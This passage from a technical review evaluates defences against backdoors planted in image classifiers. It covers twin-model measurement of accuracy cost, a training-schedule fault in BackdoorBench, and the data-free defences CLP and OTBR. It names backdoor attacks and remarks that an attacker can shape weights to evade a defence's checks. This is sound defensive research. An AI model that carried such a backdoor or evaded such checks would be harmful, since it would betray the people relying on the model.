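The third, MNTD, trains thousands of small clean and backdoored models and then a classifier to tell them apart. Its designers reported how well the classifier's scores separated the two groups, but a defender with one suspect model needs a cut-off score to classify it. When Qiu and colleagues set the cut-off using the training models, the classifier was right about half the time, no better than guessing. In one CIFAR-10 test, the scores barely separated the two groups when they trained the clean test models for eight epochs instead of four.

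Several of these complaints still hold. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning and NAD also depend on how the attacker trained the model. Results still vary by network too. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. The proof about two-class models applies to any version of Neural Cleanse that keeps the original scoring rule.

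Testing against attackers who know the defence is now more common. Such attackers were considered for about 58% of the defences in the survey. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

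## How can the accuracy cost of a defence be measured?

Papers usually measure the accuracy lost to a defence by subtracting the victim model's clean accuracy after the repair from its clean accuracy before. If accuracy falls from 92% to 90%, the reported loss is two percentage points, which readers may naturally take as the accuracy given up to remove the backdoor.

Many defences would lower the accuracy of any model, even an unpoisoned one. Fine-pruning and fine-tuning did so in the clean-data tests by Xu and colleagues. The usual measure combines this loss with any further loss that results from the poisoning. It also depends on the backdoored model's accuracy before the defence, and therefore on how the attacker trained it.

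### A twin without the backdoor

The TARE method isolates the general damage by running the same defence on a second model. This twin has the same architecture, training recipe and random seed as the backdoored model, but no backdoor. The accuracy it loses is called the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts. None of the six papers checked in the TARE study, including those that introduced Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse, NAD and ANP, ran its defence on a model that had never been poisoned.

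BackdoorBench doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero, so twins are usually trained with ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues use a twin only if the attack succeeds on it less than 5% of the time. With ten poisoned images, the Blended attack succeeded 11% to 16% of the time, so they used one image instead. When they bypassed BackdoorBench's restriction and trained twins with no poisoned images, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

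The method uses three quantities:

- reported cost = victim's accuracy before the defence − victim's accuracy after it;
- tare = twin's accuracy before the defence − twin's accuracy after it;
- interaction = reported cost − tare.

The interaction is the extra accuracy that the victim loses compared with the twin, and it can be negative. The reported cost is therefore always the tare plus the interaction. Here is the calculation for fine-tuning, averaged over eleven CIFAR-10 models backdoored with BadNets and their twins:

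| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 91.64% | 90.63% | 1.01 (reported cost) |
| Twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 (tare) |

The interaction is 1.01 − 0.13 = 0.88 points, so most of the small reported cost of fine-tuning does depend on the poisoning. Other defences gave very different results on the same victims, as this table shows in percentage points:

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
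|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

The Neural Cleanse row covers only the eight victims from which the defence removed the backdoor. Its tare includes zeros for twins that the defence correctly left unchanged. An eighth defence, ABL, ruined most of its twins.

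I-BAU and SAU reduced the twins' accuracy more than the victims'. Fine-pruning seemed to raise the victims' accuracy slightly, but it lowered the twins' by about a point. The victims started 2.06 points below their twins, so they may have had less accuracy to lose.

The tare matters to a defender who isn't sure that a model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected loss of accuracy is

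p × reported cost + (1 − p) × tare

With the figures above, fine-tuning has a smaller expected loss of accuracy than fine-pruning if p is below about 43%, and a larger one if p is higher. This holds only for BadNets. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences whose ranking depended on p in this way with BadNets, but no statistically reliable ones with WaNet or Blended.

To build a twin, someone must know which training examples the attacker poisoned, so the method suits researchers who plant the backdoor themselves. A separately trained clean model with the same architecture and training recipe can sometimes replace the twin. This substitution changed the result by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and SAU, and by 1.58 to 6.79 points for Neural Cleanse, ANP, I-BAU and ABL, whose results vary more between runs. Someone who has only downloaded a model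 cannot build either, because they do not have the training set.

### What the twin can't identify

If a defence brings models to a similar final accuracy, a model that starts with lower accuracy loses less. This alone produces a negative interaction, so the interaction does not necessarily measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor.

Comparing the repaired victims and twins directly doesn't isolate the defence's effect on accuracy. After fine-tuning, the victims were 2.94 points less accurate than the twins, but poisoning had already caused a gap of 2.06 points before the defence. The comparison can't show how much of that earlier gap the defence would have closed on a model without a backdoor.

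Xu and colleagues tested this by making clean models worse in two ways and then applying fine-tuning and fine-pruning. These models had no backdoor, so backdoor removal could not explain any of the interaction.

Some models trained with wrong labels on 1% or 3% of the images. These models started 0.38 and 1.21 points below their twins, and the interactions were −0.28 and −0.65 points. Others trained on only 90% or 75% of the images. These started 0.38 and 1.12 points lower, but the interactions, +0.01 and +0.25 points, were too small to distinguish from zero. The defences could repair much of the damage from wrong labels, but they couldn't make up for missing images.

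The right correction for a low start therefore depends on its cause. In these tests, poisoned models behaved more like models trained on fewer images, in that the defences didn't close the gap for either, but this doesn't establish how large the correction for poisoning should be. Averaged over the seven defences in the table, the reported cost is 2.34 points and the interaction is 0.36 points, or 15% of the cost. Correcting for the low start as if it came from wrong labels raises that share to 64%, while correcting as if it came from missing images lowers it to −3%. Both corrections also extrapolate from small gaps to a larger one in a different set of models. Xu and colleagues apply neither correction and recommend printing the tare beside the reported cost.

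### Victims that hadn't finished training

The twins also exposed a fault in how BackdoorBench trains some of its victims. The benchmark normally trains for 100 passes and gradually lowers the learning rate. For three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP, which hides its trigger in a slight reduction of an image's colours), the settings instead lower the rate at passes 100, 200, 300 and 400, but training ends at pass 100, so the rate never falls. The attacks' own code uses the same steps in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes, and the benchmark shortened the runs without moving the steps.

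The resulting victims are less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning trains them further, so their accuracy rises and the reported cost becomes negative.

Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. They used eleven random seeds in each condition and averaged the tares of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD. The last column is the twins' starting accuracy minus the average tare.

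| Attack | Learning rate | Twins before defence | Average tare | Twins after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 | 93.34% |
| WaNet | Falls (swapped) | 94.18% | +0.78 | 93.40% |
| BadNets | Falls (original) | 93.71% | +0.50 | 93.21% |
| BadNets | Never falls (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.08 | 93.17% |

The twins' accuracies started up to three points apart but ended within a quarter of a point of each other. Whether the defences appeared to raise or lower accuracy depended on the twins' starting accuracy. Before running the swapped versions, Xu and colleagues used the schedule to predict the tare's sign and recorded the prediction, which was correct for all 44 seeds.

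The result also held for BPP, where correcting the schedule changed the tare of the same defences from −2.01 to +0.87 points. In BackdoorBox, a different toolkit, the WaNet run is long enough for the learning rate to fall. When Xu and colleagues shortened the run, the twin's starting accuracy was 8.61 points lower, and fine-tuning and NAD then raised it by 6.10 and 7.23 points, respectively. Pruning without further training lowered accuracy under both schedules.

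Not every defence brings models to a fixed level of accuracy. I-BAU doesn't, and fine-pruning stopped doing so when tested on CIFAR-100. Repeating the swap at a poisoning rate of 1% was inconclusive because most of the backdoors failed to form.

A defender who fine-tunes an under-trained model gains accuracy, but the gain comes from finishing the training and would probably disappear with a fully trained victim. Correcting the training schedule also made the WaNet attack more reliable, producing a working backdoor in all eleven victims instead of eight.

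### Reading published comparisons again

Many papers use BackdoorBench's default settings, including *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a data-free defence called OTBR. The paper's comparison includes CIFAR-10 accuracies before and after NAD for attacks such as Trojan, whose trigger is computed to activate chosen neurons strongly.

| Attack | Before | After NAD | Change |
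|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32% | 89.87% | −1.45 |
| Blended | 93.47% | 92.17% | −1.30 |
| LF | 93.19% | 92.37% | −0.82 |
| SSBA | 92.88% | 91.91% | −0.97 |
| Trojan | 93.42% | 91.88% | −1.54 |
| Input-Aware | 90.67% | 93.18% | +2.51 |
| WaNet | 91.25% | 93.17% | +1.92 |

Accuracy rose only for the two attacks with the faulty schedule. Averaged over all seven attacks, NAD seems to lower accuracy by 0.23 points, but without those two the average drop is 1.22 points. On CIFAR-100, where Lin and colleagues used four attacks, NAD appears to raise average accuracy from 66.39% to 67.87%. Without Input-Aware and WaNet, that gain of about 1.5 points becomes a loss of about 1.3.

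Such averages favour defences that train on clean images. A data-free defence that only prunes or combines weights can't make up for the missing training, so it gets no similar gain in accuracy.

BackdoorBench's overall score for a defence, the defence effectiveness rating, makes the problem harder to notice:

rating = ½ · [max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1]

Both drops are fractions between −1 and 1. If accuracy rises, the second maximum is zero, so a defence that raises accuracy by two points gets the same rating as one that leaves it unchanged. Xu and colleagues calculated the rating for five defences from the benchmark's public results. The rating hid an accuracy gain in 13 of 15 results for the three under-trained attacks, but in none of the 25 results for five attacks with fully trained victim models.

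They also read 48 papers that propose defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy cost depend mainly on these victims. One proposes TSBD, which finds suspicious weights by making the model unlearn clean data. That paper reports a higher average accuracy with TSBD than without a defence (91.70% against 91.34%). On never-poisoned WaNet twins, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points with the faulty schedule but lowered it by 2.59 points with the corrected one. The other paper proposes CGD, which uses the image-and-text model CLIP to separate clean from poisoned training data. CGD raised the twins' accuracy by 2.43 points with the faulty schedule but lowered it by 0.41 points with the corrected one.

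The starting accuracy can't change how defences rank on the same victim model, because each drop in accuracy is measured from the same baseline. It matters when someone averages the drops over attacks, compares them between attacks, or claims that a defence improves on the undefended model.

### Accuracy when there is no attack

Abad and colleagues also ran defences on models without a backdoor, but they didn't pair each victim with a twin. On CIFAR-100, their four networks averaged 79.9% accuracy without an attack or defence. With default settings, accuracy was 68.3% after NAD, 39.6% after I-BAU and 12.6% after META-SIFT, which is about 12, 40 and 67 points lower.

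At a poisoning rate of 1%, accuracy after I-BAU and META-SIFT was almost the same as without an attack, so the poisoning can explain little of the accuracy loss. On ImageNet-1K, NAD and I-BAU reduced accuracy as severely in clean models as in attacked ones, to 0.1% and 1.2%. META-SIFT left it at 70.9%, close to the undefended average of 69.4%.

With Spectral Signatures, by contrast, the attack did add to the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100, which rose from about 11 points without an attack to 17 points at a poisoning rate of 1%. These comparisons are rough, because some runs failed and the averages may not cover the same networks.

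Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper on a defence report the defence's effect on clean models. Most of the papers they surveyed don't discuss this effect, although the number that do has grown.

### Losses that overall accuracy hides

A repaired model can keep the same overall accuracy while getting worse at some classes and better at others. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, distinguish overall accuracy from preservation, which concerns how much of its earlier accuracy a model keeps in each class. For class c, they define

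loss(c) = max(0, accuracy on c before the repair − accuracy on c after it)

If a class's accuracy improves, its loss counts as zero, so gains in one class can't cancel losses in another. Overall accuracy lets them cancel, and it also dilutes losses confined to a few classes. With 100 classes of equal size, a drop of 50 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only half a point.

Song and colleagues tested six defences with a clean-data budget of 5%, and ran each three times on the same backdoored model. They saved several versions of each repair, for example with different amounts of pruning, and chose the one with the highest overall accuracy among those whose attack success rate was 10% or less. This is oracle selection, but it means the results below come from repairs that look good on the usual measures. D3 is a fine-tuning method that pushes the weights away from their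 backdoored starting point.

| Attack and defence on CIFAR-100 | Change in overall accuracy | Average loss in the 20 worst classes | Loss in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, fine-tuning | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| BadNets, ANP | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| WaNet, ANP | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| Input-Aware, fine-pruning | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| Input-Aware, D3 | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |

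After D3, the Input-Aware attack succeeded only 0.05% of the time and overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on one class fell by 24 to 26 percentage points in each run. ANP reduced accuracy on a single class of the BadNets model by 52 points, while overall accuracy fell by less than two.

That class was the attacker's target in all three runs, perhaps because ANP pruned neurons that served both the backdoor and the class. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defence, the target class didn't lose the most accuracy in any run. Different defences also tended to damage different classes, so a defender can't just check a known list of vulnerable ones.

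Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so each image changes its class's accuracy by one percentage point, and the worst of 100 classes will tend to look bad even if the repair did little harm. Losses of 25 or 52 points are much less likely to be due to chance.

Comparing accuracy on each class before and after the repair doesn't show whether removing the backdoor caused a loss. Applying the same defence to a twin model that was never poisoned, and comparing the results class by class, would show which losses the defence causes even when there is no backdoor to remove. Class accuracy can also miss changes, because a model may start misclassifying ten images of a class while correcting ten others. Counting the images that the backdoored model classified correctly and the repaired model gets wrong would reveal these new errors.

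Defenders would need far more clean data to measure accuracy for each class than to measure overall accuracy. A 5% budget on CIFAR-100 gives them 25 images per class, and they need most of those for the repair. If they keep five per class for testing, a drop in one class's accuracy from 80% to 55% means about three correct answers instead of about four.

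## Can a backdoor be removed using the weights alone?

A defender who has downloaded a model but has no clean data can't rank its neurons by their activity on ordinary images or retrain it on them, but does have its weights. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) search the weights for the backdoor. Their method, CLP (Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning), doesn't require running the model.

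### Why a small trigger needs a sensitive channel

A trigger changes an image slightly but changes the model's answer completely. Somewhere in the network, then, a small change in the input must cause a large change in a channel's output. The Lipschitz constant measures this kind of sensitivity. For a function g, it is the smallest number L that satisfies

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′

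If a trigger changes an image by a distance of 2 and a channel's output by 10, that channel's Lipschitz constant must be at least 5. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a faint pattern over the whole image can change it as much as a bright patch in one corner.

The exact constant of a channel deep in a network is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant. The added constant cancels when two inputs are compared, so a difference z between them becomes Wz. The most that W can stretch any difference is its spectral norm:

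σ(W) = max over z ≠ 0 of ‖Wz‖ / ‖z‖

The function that turns negative values into zero never moves two values further apart, so it adds no stretching. Multiplying the norms of successive layers therefore limits the total. For channel k in layer l,

L(l, k) ≤ ‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁)

where wₖ is the row of weights that produces the channel. All the channels in a layer share the product on the right, so the defender can compare them by their own norms alone. In a convolutional layer, CLP rearranges each channel's filter into a matrix and uses the spectral norm of that matrix as an approximation. If batch normalisation (a step that rescales each channel) follows the convolution, CLP treats the two as one layer.

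A large bound doesn't prove that a channel responds to a backdoor trigger. Any channel that reacts strongly to a small trigger must have a large bound, but so may a channel that reacts to something ordinary or to a pattern that never occurs in real images. The bound can also be loose, so the backdoor channel may not have the largest norm in its layer.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much the trigger changed each channel's activity in a ResNet-18 backdoored with BadNets, and found that most channels with extreme changes also had unusually high norms. Iwahana and colleagues report that CLP and other existing methods often estimate this change poorly.

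### The pruning rule, worked by hand

In each layer, CLP calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation s of the channels' norms. It then prunes every channel whose norm is greater than

μ + u · s

The defender chooses u. A smaller value prunes more channels.

In a layer with ten channels, nine with a norm of 1.0 and one with a norm of 3.0, the mean norm is 1.2 and the population standard deviation is 0.6. With u = 2, the threshold is 2.4 and CLP prunes the large channel. With u = 3, the threshold is 3.0, which the channel's norm does not exceed, so CLP keeps it. CLP would keep it even if its norm were 30, because the larger norm would also raise the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the threshold.

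If two of the ten channels have a norm of 3.0, the mean rises to 1.4 and the standard deviation to 0.8. The threshold for u = 2 is then 3.0, so CLP prunes neither channel, although it pruned the channel with that norm when there was only one.

More generally, suppose a share p of the channels have one high norm and the rest have one low norm. The high ones then lie √((1 − p) / p) standard deviations above the mean, however large they are, and CLP prunes them only if

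p < 1 / (1 + u²)

The limit is 20% of the layer for u = 2, 10% for u = 3 and just under 4% for u = 5. Norms in a real layer vary more than this, so these limits are only a guide.

The rule can also prune a model that has no backdoor, because it compares channels only with each other. If the norms followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of them would exceed the threshold for u = 3 by chance. That is six or seven of the 4,800 convolutional channels in a ResNet-18.

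A clean set shows which channels the ordinary task uses. CLP instead relies on the assumption that backdoor channels are rare and much more sensitive than their neighbours. The defender must also assume that the model can work without those channels.

### CLP's first tests

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 with u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it cut average attack success over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut attack success from 97.47% to 1.89% at a cost of 1.04 points. ANP, with 1% of the training data, left attack success at about 18% on both datasets. (The CIFAR-10 comparison may contain a copying error, since it gives identical figures for ANP and NAD on three of the seven attacks.)

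"Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness" describes CLP as robust to the choice of u. As u was lowered on CIFAR-10, attack success usually collapsed well before clean accuracy began to fall, which left a range of safe values. Any u from 3 to 5 worked against Blended. The range was narrowest for the label-consistent attack, perhaps because its channels had less unusual norms.

The best value for CLP's setting depended more on the network than on the attack. For VGG-16, a convolutional network without shortcuts, it was about 9, which didn't work on the other networks. Zheng and colleagues recommend values between 3 and 4 in general, although they used 5 on Tiny ImageNet. They could identify these ranges because they had measured attack success at every value. In BackdoorBench's tests, CLP was among the methods most sensitive to their settings.

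### Repairing the damage without images

CLP only prunes, so it can't recover any accuracy lost to pruning. OTBR (Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing), a data-free method from Lin and colleagues, adds a repair stage. It runs the model, but only on random noise, so the defender needs the weights, the input size and the number of classes.

The defender first generates images of random pixels, gives each a random label, and takes 20 training steps that raise the victim's loss on them:

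max over θ of the average of L(f_θ(x), y)

- x is a noise image and y its random label.
- θ stands for the weights, which start at the victim's values, and f_θ for the model with those weights.
- L is the classification loss.

Each neuron's score is the sum of the absolute changes in its weights:

change(j) = ‖θⱼ(after unlearning) − θⱼ(victim)‖₁

The defender returns to the original victim and prunes the 5% of neurons with the largest scores.

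Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that change most when a model unlearns noise also tend to change most when it unlearns poisoned images. Earlier work had found the same overlap between clean and poisoned images. Lin and colleagues suggest that noise can replace clean images because unlearning either one leaves the model in a similar state, with low clean accuracy and high attack success. This makes similar weight changes plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring neurons belong to the backdoor.

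The pruned model has usually lost both the backdoor and a good deal of accuracy. OTBR repairs it by combining it with the victim, one layer at a time. To decide which neurons to combine, it solves an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. Here the pruned model's neurons are the sources and the victim's are the destinations:

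min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = bⱼ

- Tᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i of the pruned model sends to neuron j of the victim.
- Cᵢⱼ = ‖pᵢ − vⱼ‖² is the cost of sending one unit, where pᵢ and vⱼ are the weights of the two neurons.
- aᵢ = 1/n is the amount each source must send, where n is the number of neurons in the layer.
- bⱼ = change(j) / Σ change is the amount each destination must receive.

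The amounts in T then set the mixture of weights for each neuron, and the defender averages the result with the victim:

qⱼ = (1 / bⱼ) · Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ · pᵢ

new weights of neuron j = λ · qⱼ + (1 − λ) · vⱼ, with λ = 0.5 by default

In each later layer, OTBR first adjusts the incoming weights to match the mixtures in the layer before.

A small example shows what this does. Suppose a layer has four neurons with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the defender has pruned the fourth. Each source sends 1/4. The first three destinations must each receive 1/8, and the fourth must receive 5/8. If the neurons' weights are unrelated (at right angles to each other), the cheapest plan sends 1/8 from each surviving neuron to its own copy, which costs nothing, and everything else to the fourth. The first three neurons keep their original weights. The fourth becomes

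0.5 · v₄ + 0.1 · (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)

so the suspected backdoor neuron returns at half strength, mixed with its neighbours.

If every destination received an equal share, each neuron would go to its own copy, and the method would reduce to averaging the two models. Lin and colleagues also tried equal and random shares, but only shares based on weight changes worked consistently across attacks.

They also compared three versions of the repair on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

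| Attack | Pruning alone | Pruning, then plain averaging | Full OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 81.1 | 90.1 / 1.1 |
| Blended | 69.1 / 4.7 | 92.1 / 16.8 | 92.0 / 1.6 |
| LF | 54.2 / 0.8 | 91.0 / 60.4 | 87.7 / 9.7 |
| SSBA | 40.6 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 40.6 | 85.3 / 9.5 |

On SSBA, clean accuracy was 40.58% after pruning alone and 85.27% after the full OTBR method. This recovery needed no new information about the task, because averaging the pruned weights with the victim's weights put back some of what pruning had removed. Plain averaging restored more accuracy than OTBR, but also much of the backdoor. The main benefit of the transport step is therefore that it keeps the backdoor weak while accuracy recovers.

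### Sixteen tests

Lin and colleagues compared OTBR with six other defences on sixteen attack-dataset pairs: seven on CIFAR-10, five on Tiny ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100. They counted a defence as successful if the attack success rate fell below 20% and clean accuracy dropped by less than 10 percentage points.

| Defence | Clean data | Successes out of 16 | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
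| OTBR | None | 16 | 2.97 |
| ANP | 5% | 10 | 2.55 |
| NAD | 5% | 9 | 2.64 |
| Fine-pruning | 5% | 8 | 1.51 |
| RNP | 0.5% | 7 | 12.17 |
| I-BAU | 5% | 5 | 3.87 |
| CLP | None | 2 | 3.73 |

The criterion is generous. The backdoored Tiny ImageNet models start at about 56% accuracy, so a drop of almost 10 points could eliminate more than a sixth of their correct answers. Three of NAD's successes on that dataset lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 9.9 points. If the limit on attack success were 5%, as in the TARE study, OTBR would still lead, but by a smaller margin, with successes on eleven pairs compared with nine for NAD and eight for ANP. Six of the sixteen pairs use WaNet or Input-Aware, for which BackdoorBench's faulty training schedule can distort the change in accuracy.

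OTBR's accuracy loss also varies considerably around its average. On CIFAR-10, OTBR lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for BadNets and 7.6 for SSBA. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues changed only the poisoning rate of BadNets. OTBR kept attack success below 3% at all five rates, from 10% down to 0.1%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.2 points at the highest rate and by 2.7 to 3.7 points at the others.

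At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the CIFAR-10 backdoor did not form. The attack succeeded only 1.23% of the time before the OTBR repair and 1.21% after it, yet clean accuracy fell from 93.61% to 90.83%. This model is close to the never-poisoned counterparts in the TARE study, and it lost more than twice as much accuracy as the standard BadNets model did. On Tiny ImageNet, the largest loss was 8.9 points, at a poisoning rate of 1%.

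### Why do CLP's results differ so much?

CLP removed nearly every backdoor in its designers' tests and almost none in the comparison by Lin and colleagues. Results from two other papers help narrow down the cause. Iwahana and colleagues used CLP as a baseline for their method, and Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it against eleven attacks in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for attacks that at least three of the papers used, again with clean accuracy first.

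| Attack | Zheng and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Iwahana and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Lin and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 | Xu, Yang and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.5 / 1.4 | 91.3 / 33.1 | 90.1 / 77.5 | 90.7 / 12.4 |
| Blended | 94.1 / 1.9 | 90.1 / 30.5 | 91.3 / 99.7 | 90.3 / 76.3 |
| Trojan | 93.5 / 2.1 | 84.0 / 1.2 | 93.0 / 100.0 | not tested |
| Input-Aware | 92.8 / 9.9 | 90.2 / 7.4 | 90.3 / 2.2 | 91.1 / 4.5 |
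| WaNet | 94.1 / 0.6 | 10.2 / 100.0 | 81.9 / 78.4 | 89.1 / 2.0 |

The network architecture explains part of the gap. CLP weakened the Blended and Trojan attacks much more on ResNet-18 than on PreAct-ResNet18. In Lin and colleagues' own test on ResNet-18, CLP cut the success rate of BadNets to 9.0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. OTBR cut it to 8.1% on the same model but lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, so CLP was clearly the better choice there.

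One possible reason is that PreAct-ResNet18 normalises before the convolution, whereas CLP's scoring assumes that each channel is normalised after it, as in ResNet-18. Some filters in PreAct-ResNet18 therefore feed into a shortcut before the next normalisation, and CLP may score them wrongly. None of the four papers tests this explanation. A different u might also suit PreAct-ResNet18 better, as it did for VGG-16.

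But the network can't be the whole explanation. Xu, Yang and colleagues used the same network as Lin and colleagues, but CLP reduced WaNet's attack success to 2.0% in their test, compared with 78.4% in Lin and colleagues' test. Iwahana and colleagues used the same network as Zheng and colleagues and a similar training recipe, but CLP left their WaNet model with 10.2% accuracy and 100% attack success, which means that it put practically every image in the attacker's class. Zheng and colleagues saw attack success rise to 100% in the same way when they set u close to zero and CLP pruned almost everything.

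In the tests by Iwahana and colleagues, CLP pruned far too much of the WaNet model and too little of the BadNets one. If they used the same u for both, no small adjustment could have fixed both results. Their tests on ResNet-50, a larger network, showed a similar problem. Average attack success fell to 9.8%, but average clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 50.4%.

Chance may also explain some of the differences between the papers, since none of the four tables shows how much results vary between victim models trained in the same way. Only the Input-Aware attack gave similar results in all four papers. A better test would train several victim models per attack, change one factor at a time (the network, the training recipe or u) and fix u before measuring attack success.

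### Larger images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, ran both methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The paper is mainly about a new attack, but it includes four older ones for comparison, among them Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. The last column shows fine-pruning with 1% of the training data.

| Attack | No defence | CLP | OTBR | Fine-pruning |
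|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 76.5 / 99.1 | 74.2 / 0.0 | 60.5 / 99.3 | 70.2 / 0.0 |
| Blended | 76.0 / 99.9 | 66.5 / 87.9 | 71.6 / 99.1 | 71.1 / 99.5 |
| Refool | 75.7 / 97.7 | 67.8 / 87.2 | 54.3 / 98.4 | 69.9 / 48.5 |
| WaNet | 76.2 / 100.0 | 77.3 / 13.7 | 69.4 / 90.8 | 71.3 / 0.0 |

This reverses the ranking from the sixteen tests. OTBR removed no backdoor and lowered accuracy by between 4 and 21 points. CLP defeated BadNets and greatly weakened WaNet, the same two attacks that fine-pruning removed, and it kept more accuracy on both. (Its small gain on WaNet is odd for a method that only prunes, so the accuracies before and after may not be strictly comparable.)

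Lee and colleagues don't say why OTBR failed. Poor settings are a less likely explanation than in tests with defaults, because the team used what they call the optimal configuration of each defence. OTBR damaged the ordinary task without weakening the attack, which suggests that it picked out the wrong neurons when it unlearned noise. With the default 20 steps and batches of 256, OTBR would use about 5,000 noise images, or roughly five for each of the 1,000 labels, compared with about 500 per label on CIFAR-10.

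### Do backdoor channels stand apart?

Both methods assume that the backdoor occupies a small part of the network that a score can find. Lee and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on ImageNet. For each attack, they took the four channels that contributed most to the attacker's class on triggered images and checked how much ordinary images used them. Ordinary images hardly used these channels, which ranked around the 20th percentile for BadNets and Blended, the 10th for Refool and the 1st for WaNet.

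That supports pruning in general, but it doesn't show that a defender can tell from the weights which channels to prune. Ordinary images used Refool's channels less than BadNets' channels, yet CLP removed BadNets and barely weakened Refool. Apparently, a channel can serve mainly the backdoor without having an unusual norm. A defender with clean images could find such a channel by its low activity, but one who checks only norms could miss it.

 

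Some backdoors don't have channels of their own. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. It tests the attack against Fine-Pruning without the fine-tuning, with pruning stopped once accuracy had dropped by 4 points. Attack success didn't change in three of the test conditions, and even the largest drops in the others could be due to chance. The paper's explanation is that the network learns a clean-label trigger with neurons that ordinary inputs already use. The defence had clean data, so a lack of it can't explain the failure.

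The tests by Xu, Yang and colleagues show a similar but less uniform pattern for CLP. Among clean-label attacks, SIG still succeeded 93.5% of the time after pruning, but CTRL succeeded only 0.9% of the time. CLP had no effect on GCB, an attack that changes only the training labels and uses a feature of natural images as its trigger. An attacker who knows which property of the weights a defence inspects can also train the model so that this property looks normal.

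### Compression and a revised CLP

Weight-only defences can compress the model instead of scoring channels one by one. *Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data-free defence that also makes the model more compact. Xu, Yang and colleagues describe such methods as relying on a fragile link between the trigger and the target class, which compression can break. This assumes that the ordinary task survives compression better than the backdoor does.

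Xu, Yang and colleagues tested this method alongside CLP and LPP, a 2025 revision of CLP. They used CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, with a 5% poisoning rate for most attacks. Their own defence doesn't change the victim's weights, so they had an interest in showing that repairs fail, but they ran all three methods against the same attacks.

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Attacks cut below 15% |
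|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 96.4% | 0 of 11 |
| CLP | 90.1% | 34.6% | 5 of 11 |
| LPP | 89.3% | 28.8% | 5 of 11 |
| Compactness | 87.7% | 55.3% | 2 of 11 |

Compression worked only against BadNets and SSBA. Against WaNet and CTRL, it left attack success at 94% or more and clean accuracy within about half a percentage point of its original value, so the backdoor in those models was no more fragile than the ordinary task.

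LPP left a lower attack success rate than CLP against Blended (15.9% vs. 76.3%) and GCB (69.4% vs. 100%), but a much higher one against WaNet (43.3% vs. 2.0%) and CTRL (36.1% vs. 0.9%). A defender who doesn't know the attack would have little reason to prefer either defence.

### Fewer settings, and fewer ways to check them

CLP has one setting, while OTBR has at least five: the number of unlearning steps, their learning rate, the batch size, the share of neurons to prune and the weight λ in the final average. The defender must also choose the size of the noise images, the range of random labels and the first layer to repair, although the model largely determines these.

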